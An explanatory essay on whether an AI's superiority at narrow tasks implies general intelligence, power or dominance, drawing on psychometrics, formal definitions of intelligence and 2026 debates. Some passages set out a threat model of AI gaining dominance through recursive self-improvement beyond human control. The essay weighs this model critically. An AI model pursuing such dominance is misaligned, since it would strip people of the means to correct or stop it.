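# General cognitive ability, and whether superiority at narrow tasks leads to dominance

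## What is claimed when an AI is called smarter than people?

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses chess moves. The strongest engines, such as Stockfish, beat every human player but can do nothing else. A person who loses to Stockfish may still run a household, a firm or an army. Any of those jobs takes hundreds of different mental tasks, such as planning a week, judging whether a person is lying, noticing that a delivery is late, and working out what to do about a problem nobody has met before. The engine is smarter than the person at chess, but the two can hardly be compared on these other tasks because the engine cannot attempt them.

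The sentence "AI is smarter than people" can mean that an AI system beats people at some task, that it is better than they are at mental work in general, or that it could get its way against them. Researchers, company leaders and their critics disagree about how far evidence for one of these claims supports the others.

### The terms

A narrow system is an AI built for one task or a small family of tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building the most general kinds of AI, gives the examples of chess programs, image recognition software and AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

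Task superiority means outperforming the best humans at a specified task, whatever the system's ability at other tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts chess, Go, shogi and the prediction of protein structure as convincing cases, and notes that computers surpassed people at arithmetic long ago. A broad system can have task superiority too. For example, a chatbot gets through a long document faster than any human reader.

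General cognitive ability, or general intelligence, is the capacity to do well across a wide range of mental tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A new manager shows it by getting an office running within a month despite never having seen the building, the software or the staff before. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they treat it as more general the wider the range of goals and environments. On this account, general intelligence need not be at the human level. They point out that apes presumably have it despite being bad at spelling.

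How well a system performs is separate from how wide a range of tasks it can do. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts the pocket calculator, which was superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the same distinction in a grid that rates systems on both performance and generality. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reaches the grid's top level of performance but, according to *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), "is not competent at anything else".

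Google DeepMind defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Other definitions differ enough to change whether a given system qualifies. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. This definition adds autonomy and replaces cognitive tasks with paid work. An assistant that answers any question as well as a good professional, but waits for instructions after every answer, might count as AGI under DeepMind's definition but would not under OpenAI's. Definitions also differ in the level of human ability they require. *Keep the Future Human* uses a weak sense of AGI, in which a system performs at the level of an average person, and a full sense, in which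 it does roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or beyond. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads DeepMind, acknowledges in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) that no definition has universal agreement.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such a system would outdo the best physicists at physics and the best negotiators at negotiation. The comparison can be with one person or with all of humanity. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that far surpasses any one person, however clever. Bostrom also described a "strong" superintelligence that far surpasses the combined intellect of humanity. This second standard is much higher, since a system could outthink any individual and still lose to several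 billion people who divide the work among themselves. These definitions cover cognitive ability but not power.

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including through other people. The governor of a central bank has a lot of power because one decision about interest rates changes what millions of households pay on their loans. Dominance is power great and lasting enough to prevail against everyone else combined. No state or company has dominance today, because a wide enough alliance could stop any of them. Humanity has something close to it over the other large animals. Bostrom calls a lead big enough to achieve dominance a "decisive strategic advantage".

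A threat is the prospect of serious harm, and it can exist without any prospect of dominance. For example, a stolen canister of nerve gas threatens everyone nearby but does not give the thief control over the world.

### Three steps and a shortcut

With the terms apart, the argument from "an AI did something no human could" to "AI will end up in charge" has three steps:

1. From a result on one task to general ability: the system did this, so it is highly intelligent across the board.
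2. From general ability to power: whatever is highly intelligent across the board can bring about what it aims at.
3. From power to dominance: whatever has that much power can prevail over everyone else.

Another argument leaves out general ability and goes directly from one superhuman skill, such as breaking into computers or designing pathogens, to the conclusion that an AI would threaten people or control them.

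Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, made the strongest form of the claim in a post on 22 November 2026. He started from a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had released the proof two days earlier, having made it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The day after its release, the Lean community certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof are both correct. Mathematicians had yet to read the proof when Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reported on Wang's post. According to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Alpöge wrote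 that he had guided the model through the proof, so it was the joint work of a person and a machine.

In passages that Raj (2026) quotes in *Superintelligence is arriving*, Wang concludes from this that the models are going to be intelligent enough to automate all research on AI, which he says is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis. He says the remaining obstacles to their surpassing people in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". This reasoning assumes that tasks can be ranked by how much intelligence they demand, so that a system which manages the hardest has enough for the rest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny this. They hold that no single scale orders all mental tasks, and that nobody should generalise from a test of one capacity to a system's capacities overall. For the same reason, they consider a bizarre failure at one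 easy task equally poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

Wang then moved to power, arguing that such models would speed up research in biology, economics and weapons, and would be superhuman at improving themselves. Self-improvement of this kind would be a case of conversion, which means using superiority in one skill to acquire other skills or resources. Moving finally to dominance, Wang finds it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly builds better AI with no restraints, or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He also came close to the shortcut, going directly from mathematics to a weapon, when he remarked that building an atomic bomb is a homework problem compared with the Riemann Hypothesis. After the post drew a backlash, he wrote that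 "this path is not inevitable".

An older argument supports the steps from ability to power and from power to dominance. Bostrom (2009) makes it in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that preceded his book of the same name. He writes that humanity owes its dominant position on Earth to its brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. Brains made possible the complex social organisation and accumulated technology on which that position rests. If intelligence made one species dominant, greater intelligence might make something else dominant.

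### How each step can fail

Each of the three steps is a claim that if a system has one property, it also has another. Any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

Superiority at chess does not give a chess engine general ability. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) imagines all the world's grandmasters playing together against AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the game, with a full day to agree on each move. The paper would bet life savings that AlphaZero wins a hundred games before the humans win one. That is dominance at chess in the strict sense, since the program beats everyone combined, but it does not carry over to anything else. The cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark, and a self-driving car could not offer a legal move even with a chessboard in full view of its cameras. Even if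 general ability always led to power, and power to dominance, AlphaZero would not gain either beyond chess, because it lacks general ability.

But success at one task may sometimes indicate broad ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that mastering next-word prediction does bring breadth, because predicting well takes considerable knowledge of the world. Success at one task might then reveal a great deal or almost nothing about a system's general ability, depending on the task and on how the system came to succeed at it.

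General ability does not always bring power. A system could match good professionals across the whole range of mental work and still have almost no power if it ran on a computer with no network connection and only one technician, who was free to ignore it, read its answers. This would be so even though its test results accurately reflected its ability and enough power would amount to dominance. Gifted prisoners and advisers to whom nobody listens are common human examples. Power can also come without much ability. A child can inherit a throne, and people can give a mediocre computer program authority over loans or parole. A system does not have to be clever to gain power that people hand to it, a point Wang's post touches on when he says that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

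Napoleon Bonaparte's career shows that power does not always lead to dominance. His handling of the artillery at the siege of Toulon in 1793 proved to be a good sign of wider ability in war, administration and law, which helped him gain control of France and then much of Europe. Although he was the most powerful individual in Europe, his opponents had more power together, and coalitions of them defeated him in 1814 and again in 1815.

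### Threat without dominance

The shortcut has two possible destinations, a threat and control, and they call for different evidence.

Something can be a threat with little or no intelligence. The smallpox virus killed people for centuries, though it could not think and never gained power over anyone. Among AI systems, the clearest current example comes from computer security. OpenAI has designated its model GPT-6 Astra as the first to reach the "critical" cybersecurity level in its safety rules. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) explains that this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Business Standard notes that these security results are narrow by design. A hospital that loses its patient records to such an attack is harmed just as much whether or not the attacking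 program can also write a sonnet or run a company. It can therefore be sound to infer a threat from one skill even where all three steps of the longer argument fail.

Gaining control with a single skill is harder than posing a threat with it. Victims of an attack repair their systems, disconnect machines, look for the attacker and ask others for help. An attacker who wants dominance has to keep overcoming these responses, but can be a threat just by doing serious harm in the first attack.

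Dominance can also exist without harm. A system or government that could overrule everyone might use its power mildly and so far have harmed no one, but people would still have lost the means of correcting it if its conduct changed. Harm and dominance therefore need different remedies. OpenAI restricts Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, which is a sensible response to a dangerous skill, but restricting one skill would do little about the loss of control that worries Wang.

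### Why the question is live in late 2026

Company leaders have begun to announce that AI has general ability. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026), and in November Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). But days before the Astra launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). AI systems have what researchers call a jagged profile, with abilities far above the human level in some areas and below it in others. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel listed manual dexterity and reliable interpretation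 of everyday visual scenes among the things that people find easy but AI still found hard. Ben Goertzel, one of the founders of AGI research, told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing for him that he could not have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

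## What does general intelligence mean in humans, and how is it measured?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A teenager with a large vocabulary, for example, is probably also better than average at mental arithmetic, remembering a string of digits and picturing how a shape looks from behind. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations among all mental tests the positive manifold, and *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) calls it perhaps the most replicated result in all of psychology. It would therefore be reasonable to guess that someone who had proved the Riemann Hypothesis alone could do well in other fields.

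A correlation is a number that shows how closely two sets of scores go together. At 1 they rise exactly in step, at 0 one set does not help predict the other, and at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises.

### Spearman's schoolboys

The finding goes back to *General Intelligence* (1904), in which the English psychologist Charles Spearman studied children at a village school and boys at a preparatory school. At the preparatory school, he collected the boys' rankings in classics, French, English, mathematics and musical ability, and tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. Among the 22 boys who took music lessons, every pair of these measures correlated positively, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between music and pitch. Musical ability correlated more strongly with rank in classics (0.63) than with pitch discrimination.

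Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", but left its nature to later research. His evidence was weak because he studied only a few dozen children and his corrections for measurement error raised some correlations slightly above 1, which is impossible. Later studies with far larger samples confirmed that the correlations are positive, but also showed that a single shared function does not account for all of them.

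### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea can be written as a short formula:

score = loading × g + a part specific to the test

Here each person has a single value of g, the general factor, which is the same for every test. Each test has its own loading, which measures how strongly its scores are related to g. The specific part covers everything else that affects the score, including luck on the day. Under the model's assumption that the specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

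Suppose a psychologist gives a thousand people four tests (vocabulary, arithmetic, memory for digits and mental rotation) and every pair of tests correlates at 0.36. If the loadings are equal, each must be 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average, and the square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that g explains. So g explains 36% of the variance in each test, and the specific parts explain the other 64%.

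Spearman's table fits the model only roughly. Under the model, classics should correlate with each of the other subjects more strongly than music does, always in the same ratio. The ratio in the table varies between about 1.4 and 1.7.

Many studies use another method, principal component analysis, which gives a higher percentage for the same data. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible. On the usual scale, each test has a variance of 1, so the total for four tests is 4. This sum, called the first principal component, has a variance (its eigenvalue) of 1 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.08, which is 52% of the total.

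The two percentages differ because the component is a sum of whole test scores, including the parts specific to each test. The component has a variance of 2.08, of which g contributes 1.44 and the specific parts contribute 0.64. Dividing these by 4, the total variance of the four tests, gives 36% and 16%, which add up to the 52%. Four completely unrelated tests would still have a first component that explained 25% of the variance, even though they would have no common factor. The gap narrows as the number of tests grows, and with sixteen tests that all correlate at 0.36, the component explains 40%. Studies of AI systems report both kinds of percentage, so readers have to check the method and the number of tests before comparing two studies.

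### Broad and narrow abilities

Some tests correlate more strongly with each other than a single general factor can explain. Vocabulary, for example, correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation. In 1938 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed replacing the general factor with a set of separate, uncorrelated "primary mental abilities". But these abilities turned out to correlate with one another, so the general factor returned at a higher level to account for those correlations.

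The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory combines the two ideas in a hierarchy. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) summarises the current version. That version has narrow abilities, such as reasoning with quantities, at the bottom and about sixteen broad abilities, such as short-term memory, processing speed and visual processing, above them. The general factor is at the top and accounts for the correlations among the broad abilities.

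The best known of the broad abilities are fluid and crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. A common test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and picks the missing piece. Crystallised intelligence is the ability to understand and use knowledge that a culture values, and vocabulary tests measure it well. Fluid intelligence peaks in early adulthood, while crystallised intelligence tends to keep improving, so an old lawyer may know far more law than a trainee but be slower at a new kind of puzzle.

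According to Kovacs and Conway, average scores on tests of fluid intelligence have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic have risen by only two or three points in half a century. Psychologists call the rise in scores the Flynn effect.

An IQ test measures general intelligence by combining scores from many such tasks. The psychologist compares a person's total with those of people of the same age, on a scale where the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. An IQ of 115 means that the person did better than about 84% of that age group. Because IQ only shows where a person stands relative to others, someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

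In human samples, g usually explains about 40% or 50% of the variance across a varied set of tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40–60% and adds that g predicts school results, job performance, income and lifespan. So g is a useful summary, but it leaves about half of the differences between people on a typical set of tests unexplained.

### Why do the scores correlate?

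Factor analysis can extract a general factor from any table of correlations that are all positive. Kovacs and Conway point out that this is a mathematical necessity and not a discovery about the mind. The general factor therefore does not prove that people have a general ability, and researchers still need to explain why the correlations are positive.

The simplest explanation is that people differ in one underlying capacity that every mental task uses. Spearman thought of it as mental energy. Later candidates include the speed of mental operations and the efficiency of nerve transmission, but researchers have not generally agreed on any of these. The condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, is one of the more promising candidates, but it explains only about 10% of the variance in g.

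The effects of brain damage are also hard to reconcile with a single capacity. An injury can badly damage a person's spatial ability and spare their verbal ability, or do the reverse, which should not happen if both depend on the same capacity. Defenders of the single capacity reply that such injuries affect only the specific abilities lower in the hierarchy. Kovacs and Conway consider this reply weak because nobody has located the general ability itself in the brain.

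Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains a large pool of small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a random sample of them. If there are 100 bonds and each test uses 36, two tests will share about 13, which gives a correlation of 0.36 (13/36). These are the same correlations as in the four-test example, although no bond is general. Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical proof that the two explanations are statistically indistinguishable.

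Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen, who both defended g, objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, though a narrow test should use few bonds. They also noted that remembering digits forwards correlates only modestly with remembering them backwards, though the two tasks are almost the same. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, 2017) doubt that these observations are robust.

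Another explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help one another grow. A child with a better memory finds better strategies for solving problems, which in turn make the memory more efficient. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues compared this to a lake in which clean water and a rich variety of plants and animals occur together because each supports the others.

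They tested the idea by simulating 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. Every ability grew towards a limit of its own, and the limits were independent, so a person with a high limit for one ability was no more likely to have a high limit for another. Each ability also gave every other ability a small boost. Once growth had stopped, the level of an ability was:

final level = its own limit + 0.05 × the sum of the other fifteen final levels

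When the limits average 3, this formula gives final levels that average 12, so most of each ability's level comes from the other abilities' boosts. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well even though nothing in the simulation corresponded to g. Without the boosts, the correlations fell to about zero.

There is some direct evidence that people's abilities help one another in this way. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with higher scores in either vocabulary or reasoning gained more in the other. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single general factor. But the study covered only two abilities, and an outside influence such as better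 schooling might have raised both. Gilles Gignac has also objected that the general factor is already stable from the age of three, before abilities have had much time to help one another. Van der Maas and a colleague dispute this.

Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, resembles Thomson's account. They proposed that almost every test requires executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and controlling attention, as well as processes specific to its kind of material. A vocabulary question and a mental rotation problem share little besides the executive processes. Two vocabulary tests also share verbal processes, which, as Burgoyne (2022) explains, is why similar tests cluster. In Thomson's account, a test was equally likely to draw on any bond, whereas in process overlap theory, tests draw on a few general processes far more often than the rest. A narrow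 test could therefore have a high loading on g if it demanded a lot of attention.

If this theory is right, g summarises people's test scores without causing them, much as a share-price index summarises share prices. Kovacs and Conway, in *What Is IQ?*, treat IQ as an index in this sense. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a critical reply to process overlap theory, suggests a compromise in which g may biologically be a summary of many different things in the brain, but is probably a real psychological trait that affects people's scores.

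The explanations are compatible, and according to the 2017 article on network models, all of them may contribute. But what we can infer about general ability from one task depends on which explanation is right. If a single capacity lay behind every mental task, success at a very hard task would show that a mind had a lot of it. If the correlations arise because tasks use the same processes or because abilities support one another as they develop, they should appear only in minds that work in one of these ways.

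### Gardner's objection

The American psychologist Howard Gardner rejected the whole approach. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), he argued that people have several largely independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal and intrapersonal (the understanding of oneself). Conventional tests mostly examine language and logic, he said, which would explain why their results agree. He relied on evidence other than test results, including brain injuries that destroy one ability and leave others intact, and people with one outstanding gift.

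Psychologists who work with test scores reply that if Gardner's intelligences were independent, the correlations between them would be near zero, but most of those that researchers have measured with ability tests do correlate. Spatial tests correlate with verbal ones, and even music correlated with school subjects among the boys Spearman studied. These psychologists also argue that bodily skill is a talent that need not count as intelligence, and that some of what Gardner calls personal intelligence is closer to personality.

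The reply is convincing about the correlations, but it does not refute Gardner's evidence from brain injuries. Those injuries show that abilities can be separate within one person, and separate abilities can still correlate across a population.

### A pattern among people

A general factor need not have a single underlying cause. Among family cars on sale, for example, good brakes, strong acceleration and comfortable seats tend to go together because buyers who pay more get more of each. A statistician could extract a general factor of car quality from test results, even though no single part makes both the brakes and the seats good. The factor would also be a poor guide to a racing car, which accelerates very quickly but has an uncomfortable seat.

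The general factor of intelligence, or g, likewise describes differences between people. Jensen distinguished it from a mental process because, unlike a process, a factor can't be found by observing only one person. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still think and remember but would have no g because there would be no other people to compare them with.

The strength of the factor also depends on who takes the tests. Spearman noted that university students are a selected and fairly similar group, which lowers the correlations among their scores. Researchers have also found general factors in dogs and orangutans, but each factor describes how members of one species differ, so a dog's high rank among dogs does not place it on the human scale. For the same reason, skills that correlate in humans may not correlate in a different kind of mind.

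Savants are striking exceptions, with one extraordinary skill alongside serious disabilities. Some take only seconds to name the weekday of a date in a distant year, yet struggle with simple sums. Kim Peek, an American who died in 2009, could recall the contents of thousands of books but relied on his father for everyday tasks such as dressing.

Milder exceptions are to be expected, because a correlation is only a tendency. Spearman made this point about the best musician at his preparatory school, who was "far from standing high intellectually". Suppose two tests correlate at 0.36 and a person scores three standard deviations above average on one of them, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. If the scores follow bell curves, the best guess for that person's score on the other test is 1.08 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 86% of people. About one in eight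 people who score this high on the first test would still be below average on the other.

Peek's case goes well beyond this kind of scatter. He was born without the main bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two halves. Correlations from people with typical brains would have predicted his everyday abilities badly, and anyone who judged him by his memory alone would have expected him to manage a household easily.

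## Can general ability be defined for every kind of system?

The general factor only describes differences within one population, so AI researchers have looked for definitions that apply to a single system, however it is built. Most of these definitions are based on either how well a system does across many situations or how quickly it learns to do well in new ones.

### Success across all environments

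The best-known attempt is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It compares definitions psychologists had proposed and condenses them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

To make this exact, they describe every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent chooses its next action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observations and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. The rewards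 make the goal clear without language, as treats do for a dog.

An agent's universal intelligence is then:

universal intelligence of π = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person pressing keys.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
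- V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. It halves with every extra bit, so an environment that needs a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024.

The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected answer to "What number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports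 judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

Adding up performance across so many environments keeps luck from counting as intelligence. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who answers yes gets the note, so a sensible player soon says yes every time. But the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. That player does better in this environment but worse in the many simpler ones where the pattern continues.

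The definition also fits a common judgement about chess. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

### A specialist against a generalist

The formula does not always favour the more versatile agent. Suppose there are only three environments: chess, a maze and a market. Their complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits, though real ones would need much longer programs. A specialist earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere. A generalist earns half the reward in all three.

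| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Market | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

The specialist ranks first even though it fails in two of the three environments, because the formula only adds up weighted rewards. A perfect result in one heavily weighted environment can make up for failure in all the others.

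Now suppose that chess has a complexity of 3 and the market a complexity of 1. Although neither agent has changed, the specialist's score falls to 0.125, while the generalist's stays at 0.4375. Complexities can change like this because a program's length depends on the programming language or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the "reference machine" that runs it. For example, the program that describes chess is very short in a language with a built-in command for setting up a chess game.

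The choice of machine can change the weights greatly, although Legg and Hutter expected it to matter little. Changing the machine adds at most the length of a translator program to any complexity, and they thought translators between reasonable machines would be short. But the weights are powers of two, so even a 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

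Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how serious the problem is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They proved that for any agent a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent could. For example, they favour an agent that does nothing by choosing a machine that puts most of the weight on one environment, which gives normal rewards until the agent acts and none ever again. Doing nothing then counts as close to the most intelligent behaviour possible. Conversely, AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score, scores almost nothing on a badly chosen machine.

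Leike and Hutter say that such machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test for naturalness. Requiring a natural machine to have a short translator to some standard machine does not help, because someone still has to choose the standard. The extreme cases are contrived, but in the chess example, changing two bits was enough to reverse the order of two agents with similar scores. The formula therefore defines a different ranking for each machine and gives no way to choose between the rankings.

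The formula is also hard to use. No program can calculate K exactly for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that a computer can only approach the true score, which makes a practical test difficult to build. Because the formula counts only reward, it is also open to the objection that it equates intelligence with power.

### How efficiently a system learns

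An agent can get a high score on this measure without learning anything. Leike and Hutter point out that a long enough table of stored answers would do almost as well as AIXI on their version of the measure, because distant rewards count for very little.

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition that does not count this kind of success. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, after accounting for its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (its practice or training data) and how much the new tasks differ from what it already knows.

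Two people might get the same mark in an Italian exam, for instance, one after a month with a textbook and the other after ten years in Rome. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. That month would be less impressive if the first person already spoke Spanish.

Chollet therefore denies that skill at a task shows intelligence. A developer can write a grandmaster's knowledge into a chess program or let the program practise on millions of games. Either method makes it better at chess without making it better at learning draughts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report his view that AI researchers have often moved between two ideas of intelligence, success at particular tasks and adaptability. They compare these to crystallised and fluid intelligence in people.

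By Chollet's standard, it would be hard to interpret a language model's solution to a famous open problem in mathematics. The model's experience is enormous, because it trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it could not simply have repeated an answer from its training data if nobody had solved the problem before. The solution would be strong evidence of skill in mathematics, but it would not show how quickly the model would learn an unfamiliar subject from a few examples.

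Comparing very different systems also requires a common measure of priors and experience. A newborn has read nothing, but evolution shaped its brain over hundreds of millions of years. There is no agreed way to weigh that inheritance against a trillion words of training text. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzle tests reduce the problem by relying on only a few basic ideas that almost everyone has.

### Breadth and level

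In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to measure a system's breadth separately from the level it reaches. As *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) describes it, the tester sorts tasks by difficulty, meaning the resources needed to solve them, and plots how often the system succeeds at each difficulty.

Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty, with ten tasks at each. System A solves every task up to level five and none above it. System B solves half the tasks at every level, perhaps because it can do only those that involve numbers. Both solve 50 tasks, so their average scores are the same. But A is more general, because it can do any task up to a certain difficulty, while B's success depends on the kind of task. System C solves every task up to level two and none above it. It is as general as A but much less capable, as a young child might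 be compared with an adult.

Dhar and colleagues quantify this idea by defining generality as 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes around their average difficulty. But successes that extend to higher levels of difficulty are more spread out, so a system that solved all 100 tasks would count as less general than B, which solves half of them. Measuring how abruptly success gives way to failure would avoid this problem.

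A more basic difficulty is that the tasks that are hard for people are not the same as those that are hard for machines. Walking across a cluttered room is easy for most people and has long been hard for robots, while chess is the other way round. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. A system could look general if tasks are ranked by how hard they are for people, but erratic if they are ranked by how hard they are for computers.

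### Is there a free lunch?

Some researchers think that these definitions fail because no ability is truly general. One of their arguments uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search methods in 1997. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives the version for learning, in which every learning method makes the same expected number of errors when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

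For example, suppose a lamp shows red or green each day, and all eight possible sequences for three days are equally likely. If the lamp is red on the first two days, two equally likely sequences remain, one ending in red and the other in green, so no method can predict the third day better than a coin toss. The same is true whatever the lamp shows on the first two days. Predicting that the third day's colour will match the second day's is right in four of the eight sequences.

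In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, use the theorem to argue that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality. They also argue that a system with limited energy cannot spread it over infinitely many tasks, because each task's share would shrink towards zero. They say AlphaFold became so good at predicting protein shapes because its makers concentrated on that task. They doubt that a system that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match the best specialist at either.

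The authors argue that people are specialists too. Evolution equipped humans for tasks that mattered to survival, and people overlook their weaknesses because everyone else shares them. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player in history, but he plays badly compared with a good chess program. The authors argue that calling him good at chess only compares him with other humans.

They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system would have this if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills.

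The theorem supports this programme less than it may seem to, because real-world problems are not an even sample of all possible problems. Night follows day, for example, and objects stay where people leave them. If 90% of lamps keep their colour from one day to the next, a method that predicts no change is right 90% of the time. It would do badly in a world where lamps usually changed colour, but the actual world is not like that. The theorem rules out an ability that works equally well in every conceivable world, but it allows one that works on a very wide range of problems in the actual world.

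The argument about energy also assumes that each task needs its own share, but effort spent learning one skill can help with many tasks. Learning to read, for example, helps with law, cookery and engine repair. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common, but note that it can do harm when they compete for a model's capacity. They also allow that a broad system might match a specialist if it developed specialised parts internally. That may well be true, but it makes their claim harder to test, because any broad system that matched a specialist could count as a collection of specialists.

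### General or universal?

In December 2025, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. As Goldfeder and colleagues relate the argument, universal intelligence means acting intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. Hassabis claimed instead that the human brain can learn anything a computer could compute, given enough time, memory and data.

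LeCun and his co-authors reply that humans have neither kind of intelligence. With limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

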